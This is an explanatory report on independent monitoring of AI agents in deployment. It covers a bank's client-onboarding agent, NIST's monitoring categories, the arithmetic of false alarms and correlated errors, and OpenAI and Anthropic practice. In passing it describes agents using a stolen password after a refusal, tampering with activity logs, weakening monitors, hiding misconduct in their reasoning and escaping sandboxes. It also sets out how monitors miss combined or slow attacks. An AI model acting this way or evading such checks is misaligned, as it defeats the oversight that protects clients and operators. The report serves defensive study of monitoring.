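# Independent monitoring of AI systems in large-scale use

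## What an independent monitor is

A monitor is software, people or both that watch an AI system while it is in use and can raise an alarm, stop an action or keep a record. The company that develops the system (the provider) can run one, and so can the organisation that uses the system in its own work (the deployer). A monitor is technically independent when it relies on different models, evidence or infrastructure from the system it watches, so that the two tend to fail in different ways. It is organisationally independent when the people who run it do not answer to those who gain from the system running and cannot be overruled by them. Whether a monitor needs either kind of independence has become a practical question now that companies give work to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as searching databases or sending messages.

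### A bank that takes on clients with agents

On 29 July 2026 the Singapore bank OCBC (2026) announced that its private-banking arm, Bank of Singapore, was using a platform of agents called HELIOS to research wealthy prospective clients. A bank must establish who a client is and where their money came from before it opens an account. HELIOS collects and checks much of that information before the relationship manager, the banker who looks after the client, first speaks to the prospect. It also maps the person's connections, assesses risk and marks the gaps the manager still has to fill. OCBC says opening an account takes 15 business days, against an industry median of about six weeks. Over five months, more than 100 relationship managers, a quarter of the total, started using the platform and brought in around 50 clients, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore banks using AI to vet private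 banking clients, speed up onboarding*.

In the same article, Jan Ondrus, who teaches information systems at ESSEC Business School, warned that such a system can confuse people with similar names or draw wrong conclusions from fragmented data. The richest clients are also often the least visible online, so a search that finds nothing may mean that there is nothing to find or that somebody has hidden the information well. Ondrus worries that the system might treat the empty result as reassuring.

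A monitor would run alongside this process and receive a copy of each search, each document the agent opened and each draft report. It would check them for problems, such as two birth dates in one file. It could then alert the compliance department, hold the report back from the manager, or store the record for later. This is an illustration, since OCBC's announcement describes human reviewers but no separate monitor of HELIOS. OCBC also plans to use HELIOS for "ongoing monitoring of customer activity", which is different from the monitoring of the agent described here.

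### What counts as monitoring

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives an official definition of monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It covers any type of measurement, potentially continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. Monitoring counts as post-deployment once the system is at least partly in operation. The definition is broad enough to include a quarterly survey of users, and it doesn't require the power to stop anything. NIST staff held three workshops with over 250 participants, reviewed 87 papers, and sorted what they found into six categories, each with a guiding question. The bank examples below are hypothetical.

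| Category | NIST's question | What a monitor might look for at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The agent merges two people with the same name more often than it did last month |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | A sanctions database stops responding and the agent carries on without it |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Managers sign off reports without opening the sources |
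| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | A prospect's website contains hidden text telling the agent to ignore a conviction |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | A file goes forward without the required evidence of where the money came from |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Applicants with little presence online are turned away far more often than others |

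Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. Operational and compliance monitoring took up a smaller share of both the workshop remarks and the literature than the other categories, though both matter to a bank.

Three other safeguards are easy to confuse with a monitor. One is a test before release. Rao and colleagues call such tests valuable but limited, since they mostly take place in controlled settings, while real users and real data vary in ways that nobody planned for. The same input can also produce different outputs. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. Even if HELIOS handled a thousand prepared identities correctly in a test, that result would not show what the agent did on a Tuesday in September with a name that was not in the set.

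The difference between monitoring and auditing is less settled. A workshop participant asked NIST about it, and the report lists it as an open question. One workable distinction is timing and coverage. An auditor periodically judges a sample of cases against stated criteria, while a monitor sees cases as they occur, or soon after, and can act in time to prevent harm. The two are complementary because a monitor's records are useful to an auditor.

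People who approve single decisions are a real control, but they see only part of what the system does. At Bank of Singapore, relationship managers review and refine an AI-drafted report on a client's source of wealth before internal review teams assess it. The manager sees the draft, but not the searches behind it or the pattern across everyone else's drafts. If the agent passes over a prospect altogether, the manager has no draft to review. OCBC says an earlier tool cut the average time to prepare such a report from ten days to one hour. A manager who once spent days reading the documents would probably have noticed things that someone reading a finished draft will not.

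### Degrees of independence

Engineers worked out most of the relevant distinctions for spacecraft and submarines, in what they call independent verification and validation (IV&V). This means checking that software meets its specification and does what its users need. NASA's *IV&V Overview* gives a three-part definition of independence from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Technical independence means that the checkers use their own expertise to assess the product. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the check and decides what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means that the developer does not control the checkers' budget. In this report, organisational independence means managerial and financial independence together.

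Monitors of AI systems can be arranged along the same lines, from almost no separation to a great deal.

The least independent arrangement is a system that checks itself. In American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, Forrester analyst Indranil Bandyopadhyay says that Goldman Sachs, which plans to use Anthropic's Claude model, can prompt the model to cross-check its own outputs before presenting them. This needs no second system and offers no independence in either sense.

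A second model from the same provider gives a little more independence. The Paypers' *Kyndryl, Incore Bank, Google Cloud pilot agentic AI KYC* describes a trial close to this at Incore Bank in Switzerland. The services company Kyndryl combined onboarding agents, Google's Gemini models, rules written as code and "guardrail agents" in one package. A guardrail agent can have its own instructions and look at a case afresh, but the bank still depends on one set of suppliers for both the work and the check on it.

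When a separate team inside the company does the monitoring, different people make the decisions. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) calls this form internal. One company writes and checks the software, but the checkers report to a different level of management. They already know the product, which saves time and money, but they share a culture with the developers, and the council considered them prone to errors of omission and to pressure from colleagues.

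When a separate supplier does the checking, the checkers and developers have different employers. On the Shuttle, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology checked software written by development contractors such as IBM. But the checkers and developers reported to NASA at the same level, and the council counted this as a modified form of independence because the same organisation directed and funded both.

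At the far end stands a body outside the company, one that neither profits from the system nor takes orders from those who do. The US Navy's Trident submarine programme came near this by having one naval laboratory develop the software and another check it. For the bank, the counterpart would be a public supervisor or an assessor that the bank could not dismiss. An embedded assessor, an outside organisation with access inside an AI company, may belong here too, depending on who pays it and who can end the arrangement. (The council used "embedded" for nearly the opposite: checkers inside the developer who report to the same managers as the development team.)

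A monitor can report to someone outside the programme it checks and still depend on that programme for money. The safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme. The National Research Council concluded that the office was not financially independent, because part of its funds for this work came from the Shuttle programme office.

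Too much separation can make a monitor too slow. The US Air Force told the council that its independent checkers had found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and that their presence gave developers a reason to take care. It had also found that the further removed the checkers were from daily development, the longer their findings took to arrive. That delay is tolerable in a review of software that will fly next year, but it would be a serious defect in a monitor that has to stop a payment.

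Industrial safety rules set the degree of independence according to the hazard. The standard IEC 61508, quoted in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, requires an independent person, department or organisation to assess a safety system, depending on the level of safety needed. Even when the standard requires an independent organisation, Omron's *is there any correlation between the level of independence required* explains that a company may use its own people if they are separate in management and other resources from those responsible for the main development.

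### One kind of independence without the other

Technical and organisational independence can come apart, and a buyer who asks only for "an independent monitor" may get either.

Bandyopadhyay proposes a check for trade accounting in which a language model extracts a settlement amount from a document and an ordinary program compares it with the ledger entry. The program is technically independent of the model because it uses a different method and different evidence, so it is unlikely to repeat an error in the model's reading. But if the department that benefits from faster processing also runs the program, the department head can loosen the rules or switch them off in a busy week.

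Suppose the bank hires an outside firm to review HELIOS's files, and the firm runs the same underlying model over the same search results. Nobody in sales can overrule the firm, but it may still attribute a stranger's fortune to the client, just as the agent did. The National Research Council saw a similar risk in shared software tools. It thought checkers who borrowed the developer's tools should test them separately, in case the tools masked errors.

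OCBC says its compliance function will now pass "high-quality leads" to relationship managers. If compliance also ran the monitor for HELIOS, it would be checking a system whose output helps it bring in business. Whether this would soften its judgement depends on how the bank measures and rewards its compliance staff, and OCBC's announcement doesn't include those details.

### The analogy with other industries

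The popular case for independent monitoring compares AI with other systems that have supervisors. Charles Yeomans makes this comparison in *Every Powerful System Has a Supervisor. AI Doesn't. Should It?* (RTInsights, July 2026). Pilots have air traffic control, reactors have monitoring systems with authority to shut down the core, and banks have risk officers who do not report to the trading desk. He argues that each supervisor has different inputs and different ways of failing from the system it supervises, and that people built each one only after a disaster. In his view, a supervisor for language models would have to be something other than a language model, with its own store of established facts, the authority to withhold an answer, the capacity to keep learning on the devices where the work happens, and reasoning that an investigator can follow afterwards.

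Yeomans is chief executive of Atombeam, a technology company. Atombeam (2026) says it is developing a "new AI architecture" that learns continuously, has "real memory" and is light enough for chips and devices. This description closely matches several items on his list. Atombeam warns on its fundraising page that the product is still in development and may not perform as expected. None of this refutes his argument, but it is a reason to test the argument before accepting his specification.

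The comparison is strongest on conflicts of interest, which are just as much a problem with AI. A trader who gains from a risky position is a poor judge of its risk, and a sales department that wants a client is a poor judge of a report that clears him.

Some of Yeomans's examples support less than he concludes from them. He cites a surgical checklist that cut deaths by nearly half across eight hospitals in a pilot. The surgical team goes through such a checklist itself, so the result is evidence for checking but little evidence on whether the checker must be independent. He also cites the two airliners that collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They were flying in uncontrolled airspace without any supervision, so the accident doesn't show how much separation between supervisor and pilot is enough.

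The larger difficulty is that the older fields agree on what failure looks like. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a prescribed distance apart, a reactor's protection system acts when a reading passes a set limit, and a risk officer can compare a trader's position with the permitted one. Rao and colleagues found no such agreement for AI. Practitioners lack reliable sets of correct answers to measure against and are often unsure what to measure. The term "AI incident" has no clear definition, and each incident database applies its own criteria. At the bank, an error in a source-of-wealth report may come to light only years later, if at all. Until it does, nobody can calculate the monitor's miss rate, the share of harmful events it fails to flag, and an absence of alerts could mean either that the agent is working properly or that the monitor is missing its errors. The settlement amount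 is an exception because it can be checked against a ledger entry. The analogy is strongest for tasks like that and weakens as the work requires more judgement.

Researchers cited by Rao and colleagues warn that an AI system might change its behaviour if it is aware of being monitored. This is another difference from a reactor, which behaves the same whether or not someone has attached a gauge.

### Three claims

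Arguments like Yeomans's run together three claims that need different evidence.

Monitoring is needed only if tests, audits and human approvals miss harms that someone watching the system could have caught. Rao and colleagues report that stakeholders agree on the need, but people who attend workshops on monitoring could be expected to agree. Showing that the monitor must be independent requires evidence that an independent monitor catches harms a dependent one misses, or resists pressure that a dependent one gives in to. NIST's report lists "Who monitors?" among its open questions, and one participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring after so many compliance failures. Technical and organisational independence may well differ in whether they provide these advantages.

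Whether the losses avoided exceed the cost of an independent monitor depends on how likely and how large the losses are, what share of them the monitor would prevent, and what it costs to run, including staff time spent on false alarms. A bank with around 50 new clients and a human reviewer on every file could accept the case for monitoring and for independence and still decide that an independent monitor would not pay for itself.

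## How a monitor works, from log to intervention

Suppose a bank's onboarding agent needs a court record to complete a file on where a client's money came from. The court-records service refuses the request because the bank's subscription doesn't cover it. The agent finds a relationship manager's password in a shared folder, logs in with it and downloads the record. Five steps lead from the login to any response by the bank: capturing the action, scoring it automatically, sorting the alarms, having a person review them, and intervening. Each step uses only what the previous one passed on, so later steps can rarely correct an early error.

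### One login, five steps

Capture records the login in a log entry, with its time, account and destination. It also records as much as possible of what led up to the login, including the manager's instruction, the refusal a minute earlier and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). If the log leaves out the refusal, the login looks like any other.

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) also uses client onboarding to explain why capture is difficult. Recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive, and several companies hold the records and don't share them. In the login case, the court service might hold the record of the refusal while the bank holds the record of the download.

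Logging can stop without anyone noticing. At Anthropic, one internal setting switched off both the blocking of biological-weapons content and the logging of alerts on contractors' platforms for 11 months, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. An agent may also alter the log. Chetan Arora, who teaches software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that roughly one in five of the agents involved in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had tried to tamper with their own activity records. *Article 14 at runtime*, a forum post that promotes an open-source monitoring tool, recommends a log in which each entry carries a code computed from the entry before it. If an old entry is changed, it no longer matches the code in the next one, which exposes the tampering. This method doesn't reveal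 actions that were never logged.

Automatic scoring gives each log entry a number or a label, and anything above a set threshold raises an alarm. The simplest scorer is a fixed rule, such as "raise an alarm when an agent uses a password issued to a person". Rules are predictable and easy to run, but they miss whatever nobody thought to list. A language model can read the instruction and the chain of thought and judge whether the login fits the task. Activation probes are small classifiers that detect suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity while it runs, so they don't depend on what the model writes. OpenAI uses probes as a first screen for much of its traffic and accepts many false alarms to reduce misses, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking*. It also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag to the next reviewer,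 which provides some evidence of what the probes miss.

Scorers are weakest when the harm lies in a combination of actions. *Article 14 at runtime* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each call looks innocent, but the three in sequence could be a theft. Arora expects current monitors to miss slow, persistent attempts, coordination between several agents, and the use of a permitted tool for a purpose nobody intended. He argues that a monitor should treat a refusal followed by an attempt through another route as a warning sign. That rule would catch the login at the bank if the log includes the refusal.

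Sorting reduces all the alarms to a short queue, usually with a summary of each case. At OpenAI, an investigative agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation. At the bank, the equivalent would be checking whether the manager was at her desk and logging in herself. Sorting fails when it closes a real alarm as harmless or when the summary omits an important detail. A wrongly closed alarm is hard to discover because no person ever sees it.

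A human reviewer receives the queue and decides whether to close a case, investigate it further or act. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that this takes knowledge of the field as well as skill in handling alerts. A reviewer of onboarding cases, for example, may have to tell a defensible judgement from a discriminatory one. Drawing on experience in cybersecurity, they also warn that analysts who face thousands of alerts a day routinely miss the important ones.

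*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by researchers from Oxford University, SaferAI and elsewhere, describes another problem besides fatigue. When an agent submits code with an explanation, the reviewer reads the explanation before the code or alongside it, and tends to confirm the stated intent instead of judging the code independently. The researchers expect this to affect careful reviewers too. A note from the bank's agent saying "retrieved court record using available credentials" would make the login sound routine.

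Intervention turns the reviewer's decision into a change in what the agent can do. The bank could pause the agent, revoke its access to the shared folder, or remove the court record from the file. This step fails when the decision comes too late or when nobody has the authority to make it. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' public documents name nobody with the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. The documents name an executive who could authorise temporary internal use before an audit was complete, but nobody who could withdraw that authorisation. The companies may have assigned these powers without publishing them.

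### Why most alarms are false

Because harmful actions are rare, even an accurate scorer produces mostly false alarms. In an example with invented numbers, agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The scorer misses 5% of the harmful actions, so it flags 95. It also flags 0.5% of the almost 10 million harmless actions, which produces about 50,000 false alarms. Only about one in 500 alarms is real.

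Now add a second stage, a filter that keeps 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones.

| | Scorer alone | Scorer and filter |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms reaching a person | 95 | about 86 |
| False alarms reaching a person | about 50,000 | about 500 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 0.2% | about 15% |
| Human review at five minutes each | about 4,200 hours a day | about 49 hours a day |
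| Harmful actions that no person sees | 5 | 14 or 15 |

The filter reduces the number of reviewers needed, on eight-hour shifts, from more than 500 to about six. Reviewers also find a real problem in about one case in seven, which makes it easier to stay alert. But the filter can't recover the five harmful actions that the scorer never flagged, and it discards nine or ten more. The whole chain therefore misses about 14.5% of harmful actions, up from 5%, even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

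This would be hard to learn from spot checks. The filter discards about 49,500 alarms a day. Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 at five minutes each would take 83 hours, and it would take five such samples, on average, to find one real case. A company can get a better estimate by planting harmful actions and counting how many come through, although planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

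Published figures for real scorers are scarce. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses to find harmful user requests. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking the model to assess the conversation and report whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should look at it. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

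At that rate the scorer in the example would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day instead of 50,000. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues counted conversations, not actions. Their 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so harm that both overlooked doesn't lower it. The model that held the conversation also assesses it, so the check has no technical independence.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

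A blocking monitor would have held the login while scoring it, whereas an after-the-fact monitor would have let it through and examined the log later.

The Indian Express summarises a basic blocking monitor described by researchers at METR, an organisation that studies the risks of AI systems. One AI system reviews each action an agent proposes. If it judges the action potentially harmful, it pauses the run and asks a person whether to approve the action. METR also listed ways this can fail: a harmful action may fall outside the monitoring criteria, never reach the monitor, or evade detection, and the person may wrongly approve it.

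Blocking can prevent a harmful action, which matters most when nobody can undo it, as with a payment to a fraudster. It also causes delays, because every checked action waits for a score and every false alarm holds up legitimate work. In the illustrative example, a blocking monitor without a filter would stop about 50,000 harmless actions a day.

Companies therefore tend to block selectively. Carlucci and colleagues describe human approval for commands outside an approved list, human review before an agent's code enters the shared codebase, and classifiers that block higher-risk actions in the most autonomous work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes after-the-fact monitoring from blocking measures, which include code reviews, sandboxes (isolated environments for running an agent) and blocking classifiers.

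After-the-fact monitoring doesn't slow the agent, but the response comes late. Carlucci and colleagues note that a risk score may arrive after a person has approved and merged the code. In a half-hour delay, an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 more actions. The delay grows with longer tasks if the monitor waits for the session to end. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for its most advanced training runs and for the internal use of Codex, its coding agent, according to NDTV Profit.

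Even a late alarm can prevent much of the harm when it builds up over many steps. A late alarm couldn't stop the agent at the bank from logging in, but it could keep the court record out of the client's file and stop the agent from using the password again. When OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face breach through its newer monitors, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the replay itself on an incident it already understood.

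Another reason to keep monitoring separate from the agent's rewards during training is that lowering rewards for visible misconduct may teach models to hide it rather than stop. OpenAI has seen models hide misconduct in their reasoning while continuing to do it. When a training sample triggers an alarm, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training, so that the model gains nothing by hiding from the monitor.

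### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Carlucci and colleagues looked for hazards that testing a model alone would miss. They applied three hazard-analysis methods from systems-safety engineering to an imaginary AI company, which they constructed mainly from public documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their analysis therefore shows how companies describe their controls rather than how well those controls work in practice, and they call for operational data to check their findings.

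According to a company post from March 2026, OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and human review came about 30 minutes after an interaction ended. The monitor received the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and the results of its tool calls. Over five months, the system escalated about 1,000 cases of moderate severity.

Anthropic described a layered monitoring system in April 2026. One monitor read only the model's output, for a limited share of the traffic. Another also read the prompt and sampled the riskiest categories more heavily. A second stage discarded most of the alarms and summarised the rest, and people reviewed roughly 30 summaries a week. At that rate, reviewers would need about 20 weeks to read the alarms that the filter in the illustrative example lets through in one day. Anthropic must have much less traffic, a much stricter filter,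 or summaries that each cover many cases.

OpenAI's 99.9% and Anthropic's 30 summaries measure different things, so we can't use them to rank the companies. Coverage is the share of activity that passes through a monitor, whether or not the monitor recognises the harmful part. It also depends on what the company counts as the total. OpenAI's figure referred to internal coding, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledged that the company had not monitored all training runs and other uses of its models that involved tools. Even for internal coding, the figure may have been too high for a time. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that outside testers found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

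The most recent account, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026), describes four automated layers followed by a human response. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal Codex traffic, as well as every evaluation and reinforcement-learning (training by reward) run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. When paging is switched on, high-priority alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes. In September, the monitors flagged a breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

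However, Diario TI reports that false alarms keep OpenAI from running paging around the clock for everything. Alerts from the most advanced training runs can page someone at night, while most others wait for working hours. Monitoring nominally covers all internal Codex traffic, but paging for it is off. OpenAI's October post also gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't put its monitors' miss rate into a calculation like the one above.

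The response to alerts is becoming more automatic. In August OpenAI expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a critical alert was false. By October some critical alerts could trigger a pause without waiting for a person, and the company was developing a safeguard that would pause the work automatically if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

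A bank that rents a model gets less than this. OpenAI monitors some outside uses of its most capable models, but it doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to its own reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system can pause a conversation, and a business customer can have alerts sent to its own security team. The customer then has to provide staff for human review and most of the intervention.

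Anthropic has also changed its practice since the spring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes improvements to the company's containment and monitoring systems after its models gained unauthorised access to outside computers.

### A monitor needs a written boundary

Nobody can say whether the agent at the bank did wrong without knowing what it was allowed to do. As Arora writes, "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against." If the agent's instructions were to "complete the file using available resources", a password in a shared folder arguably counts as one.

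A usable boundary for this agent would list the databases it may search and its own passwords, and require it to refer any refusal to a person. A scorer can check each of those conditions against the log. Vague instructions are harder to check, and the agent may misread them. OpenAI said two of its agents had read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

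The boundary also needs an owner who keeps it up to date. Arora warns that an agent can gain access to one tool after another until it does far more than anyone approved, without any one step looking like an incident. Carlucci and colleagues found that companies' public documents describe the controls that enforce a policy, such as command lists and sandboxes, but not who writes the policy. They expect these controls to loosen over time as staff grant exceptions, delete rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the volume of work grows. Each decision can be reasonable by itself, but together they weaken the controls, and a problem may eventually pass through every layer.

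### When the model changes

Replacing the model can immediately create a gap in monitoring. The company set the monitor's thresholds by watching the old model, and the new one may behave differently from its first day. Suppose the old agent always tried a second route as a separate, visible step, and the bank wrote a rule to catch that. A new agent might try five routes inside one script, and the rule would no longer fire. Carlucci and colleagues see a particular danger when staff start using a new model before anyone has finished testing it or built a suitable monitor.

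GPT-6 Astra's model card reports "a substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can detect problems from the model's chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. A company that switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra and kept a monitor that relied on written reasoning would have got weaker evidence from it.

Changing the model inside the monitor can cause a similar problem. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors caught significantly more cases when they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol than on two other models from the same generation, partly because OpenAI had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol. OpenAI would need to retune those instructions for a successor model.

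Carlucci and colleagues propose that when a model outgrows its safeguards, the company be required to either upgrade them or limit what the model can do. The bank could, for example, let a new agent read files but not log in to outside services until staff have run recorded cases through the monitor and measured its miss and false alarm rates again. A bank that rents its model would need to arrange advance notice of the replacement in its contract with the provider.

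## What independence adds, and how shared errors reduce it

If a bank's monitor misses too many harmful actions, the bank can add a second monitor and respond whenever either one raises an alarm. A harmful action then gets through only if both monitors miss it. How often that happens depends on each monitor's miss rate and on whether the two tend to miss the same actions.

### The arithmetic of two checks

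Call the monitors A and B. If A misses a share p₁ of harmful actions and B misses a share p₂, the share that both miss is

p₁·p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Both monitors miss a share p₁·p₂ of harmful actions when their misses are unrelated. If each monitor misses 10%, B misses a tenth of the 10% that A misses, or 1% of the total. The rest of the formula corrects for shared misses. The correlation r is 0 when an action that A missed is no more likely than any other to get past B, and 1 when A and B miss exactly the same actions. The square root is the product of the standard deviations of the two monitors' misses, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), and multiplying it by r gives the share of actions to add. With miss rates of 10%, each standard deviation is 0.3 and their product is 0.09. A correlation of 0.5 therefore adds 4.5 percentage points to the 1%, so the two monitors together miss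 5.5% of harmful actions.

The formula makes no assumption about how monitors work. It is just the definition of correlation between two yes-or-no events, rearranged.

| Correlation between misses | Harmful actions that both miss | Share of A's misses that B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

When the two miss rates are equal, the correlation r equals the fraction of B's benefit that the bank loses. If r were 0, B would cut the misses by nine percentage points, from 10% to 1%. At r = 0.5, it cuts them by only 4.5 points, to 5.5%.

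The same arithmetic applies to an agent and its monitor. If the agent attributes a stranger's wealth to a client, the error goes undetected only if the monitor makes the same mistake. So a monitor's accuracy on the files the agent gets wrong matters more than its average accuracy.

Independence also increases false alarms. If A and B each flag 0.5% of harmless actions and their false alarms are unrelated, together they flag almost 1%. With 10 million actions a day, as in the earlier example, that means about 100,000 false alarms, compared with 50,000 from either one alone. If their false alarms had a correlation of 0.5, there would be about 75,000.

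### Independent protection layers

Engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots multiply failure rates in this way, and have rules about when they may. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), an analyst estimates how often something goes wrong and multiplies that by the probability that each protection fails. Suppose a fault would overfill a petrol tank once in ten years, and an alarm and an automatic shut-off valve each fail one time in ten. Multiplying gives one spill in 1,000 years. If the alarm and valve failures had a correlation of 0.5, the tank would spill about once in 180 years.

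The multiplication is valid only for an independent protection layer. According to the consultancy Primatech, such a layer must work regardless of what started the accident, whether a component of another layer has failed, and what conditions made another layer fail. An analyst must therefore look for common-cause failures, in which one cause, such as a power cut, disables several protections at once.

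British regulators took up the method for petrol tanks after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace-safety regulator, examined how site operators were applying it, to help improve guidance. According to slides from HSE's laboratory (HSE, 2016), LOPA requires every layer to be independent of the others and of the process control system, and significant dependent failure breaks this assumption. The slides describe the human operator as a particular difficulty. An operator who runs the process may also be counted as one of its protections, and may be relying on the control system's own sensor. If that sensor fails, the operator has no reason to act.

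A relationship manager who checks an agent's draft using only the documents the agent chose is in much the same position as a monitor that reads only the agent's summary. A monitor that the watched system can alter is not independent of that system, whatever model the monitor runs on.

Under the strict rule, an analyst gives a dependent layer no credit. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo‐independent protection layers in risk analysis* (2015) argues that this is too pessimistic, because a partly dependent layer still reduces the risk, but that treating it as independent is too optimistic. The strict rule sets r to 1 in the formula, and plain multiplication sets it to 0. For two language models, the true value is somewhere in between, and researchers have begun to measure it.

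### How often language models err together

Much of the early evidence comes from multiple-choice exams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

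These percentages can't be used as r, because they cover only cases where both models are wrong, and r depends on how often that happens. They do show that when two models agree on an answer, both may be making the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers allowed for those similarities. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared each of 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. They found that more capable models' mistakes overlapped more, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. A bank that upgrades both its agent and its monitor may therefore get fewer errors from each, but a larger proportion of those errors may be shared.

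*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides correlations that do fit the formula. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli marked each of the 1,000 answers against the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

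Kohli measures the effect of this on a panel with a formula from survey statistics, in which n judges with an average correlation of r provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For these nine judges the result is 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/r, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. By a rougher estimate, panels of human annotators were about twice as independent as the models.

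The difficulty of the questions explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Human disagreement about many of the sentences is a bigger concern, because some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that the majority rejected.

Kohli's panel included models as old as GPT-4o. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer ones. Each model picked the better response in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for models used as judges. The group with the strongest individual judges was also the most correlated.

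| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three rival companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would produce. The correlation between the errors of a frontier model (one of the most capable available) and those of an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) averaged only 0.07.

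If a frontier judge errs in 8% of cases, the two-check formula and these results imply that a second frontier judge, with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.56, would catch about 40% of the first judge's errors. A small open-weight judge that errs in 34% of cases, with a correlation of 0.07, would catch about 55%, because its errors overlap less with the first judge's. But the small judge would also dispute a correct verdict in about 30% of all cases, compared with about 3% for the second frontier judge, and someone would have to review those disputes.

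The benefit shrinks on a task closer to monitoring. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the GPT, Claude and Grok judges averaged 71% accuracy, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. At those rates, a second judge would catch only about 28% of the first judge's errors. A majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time, which is below their individual average.

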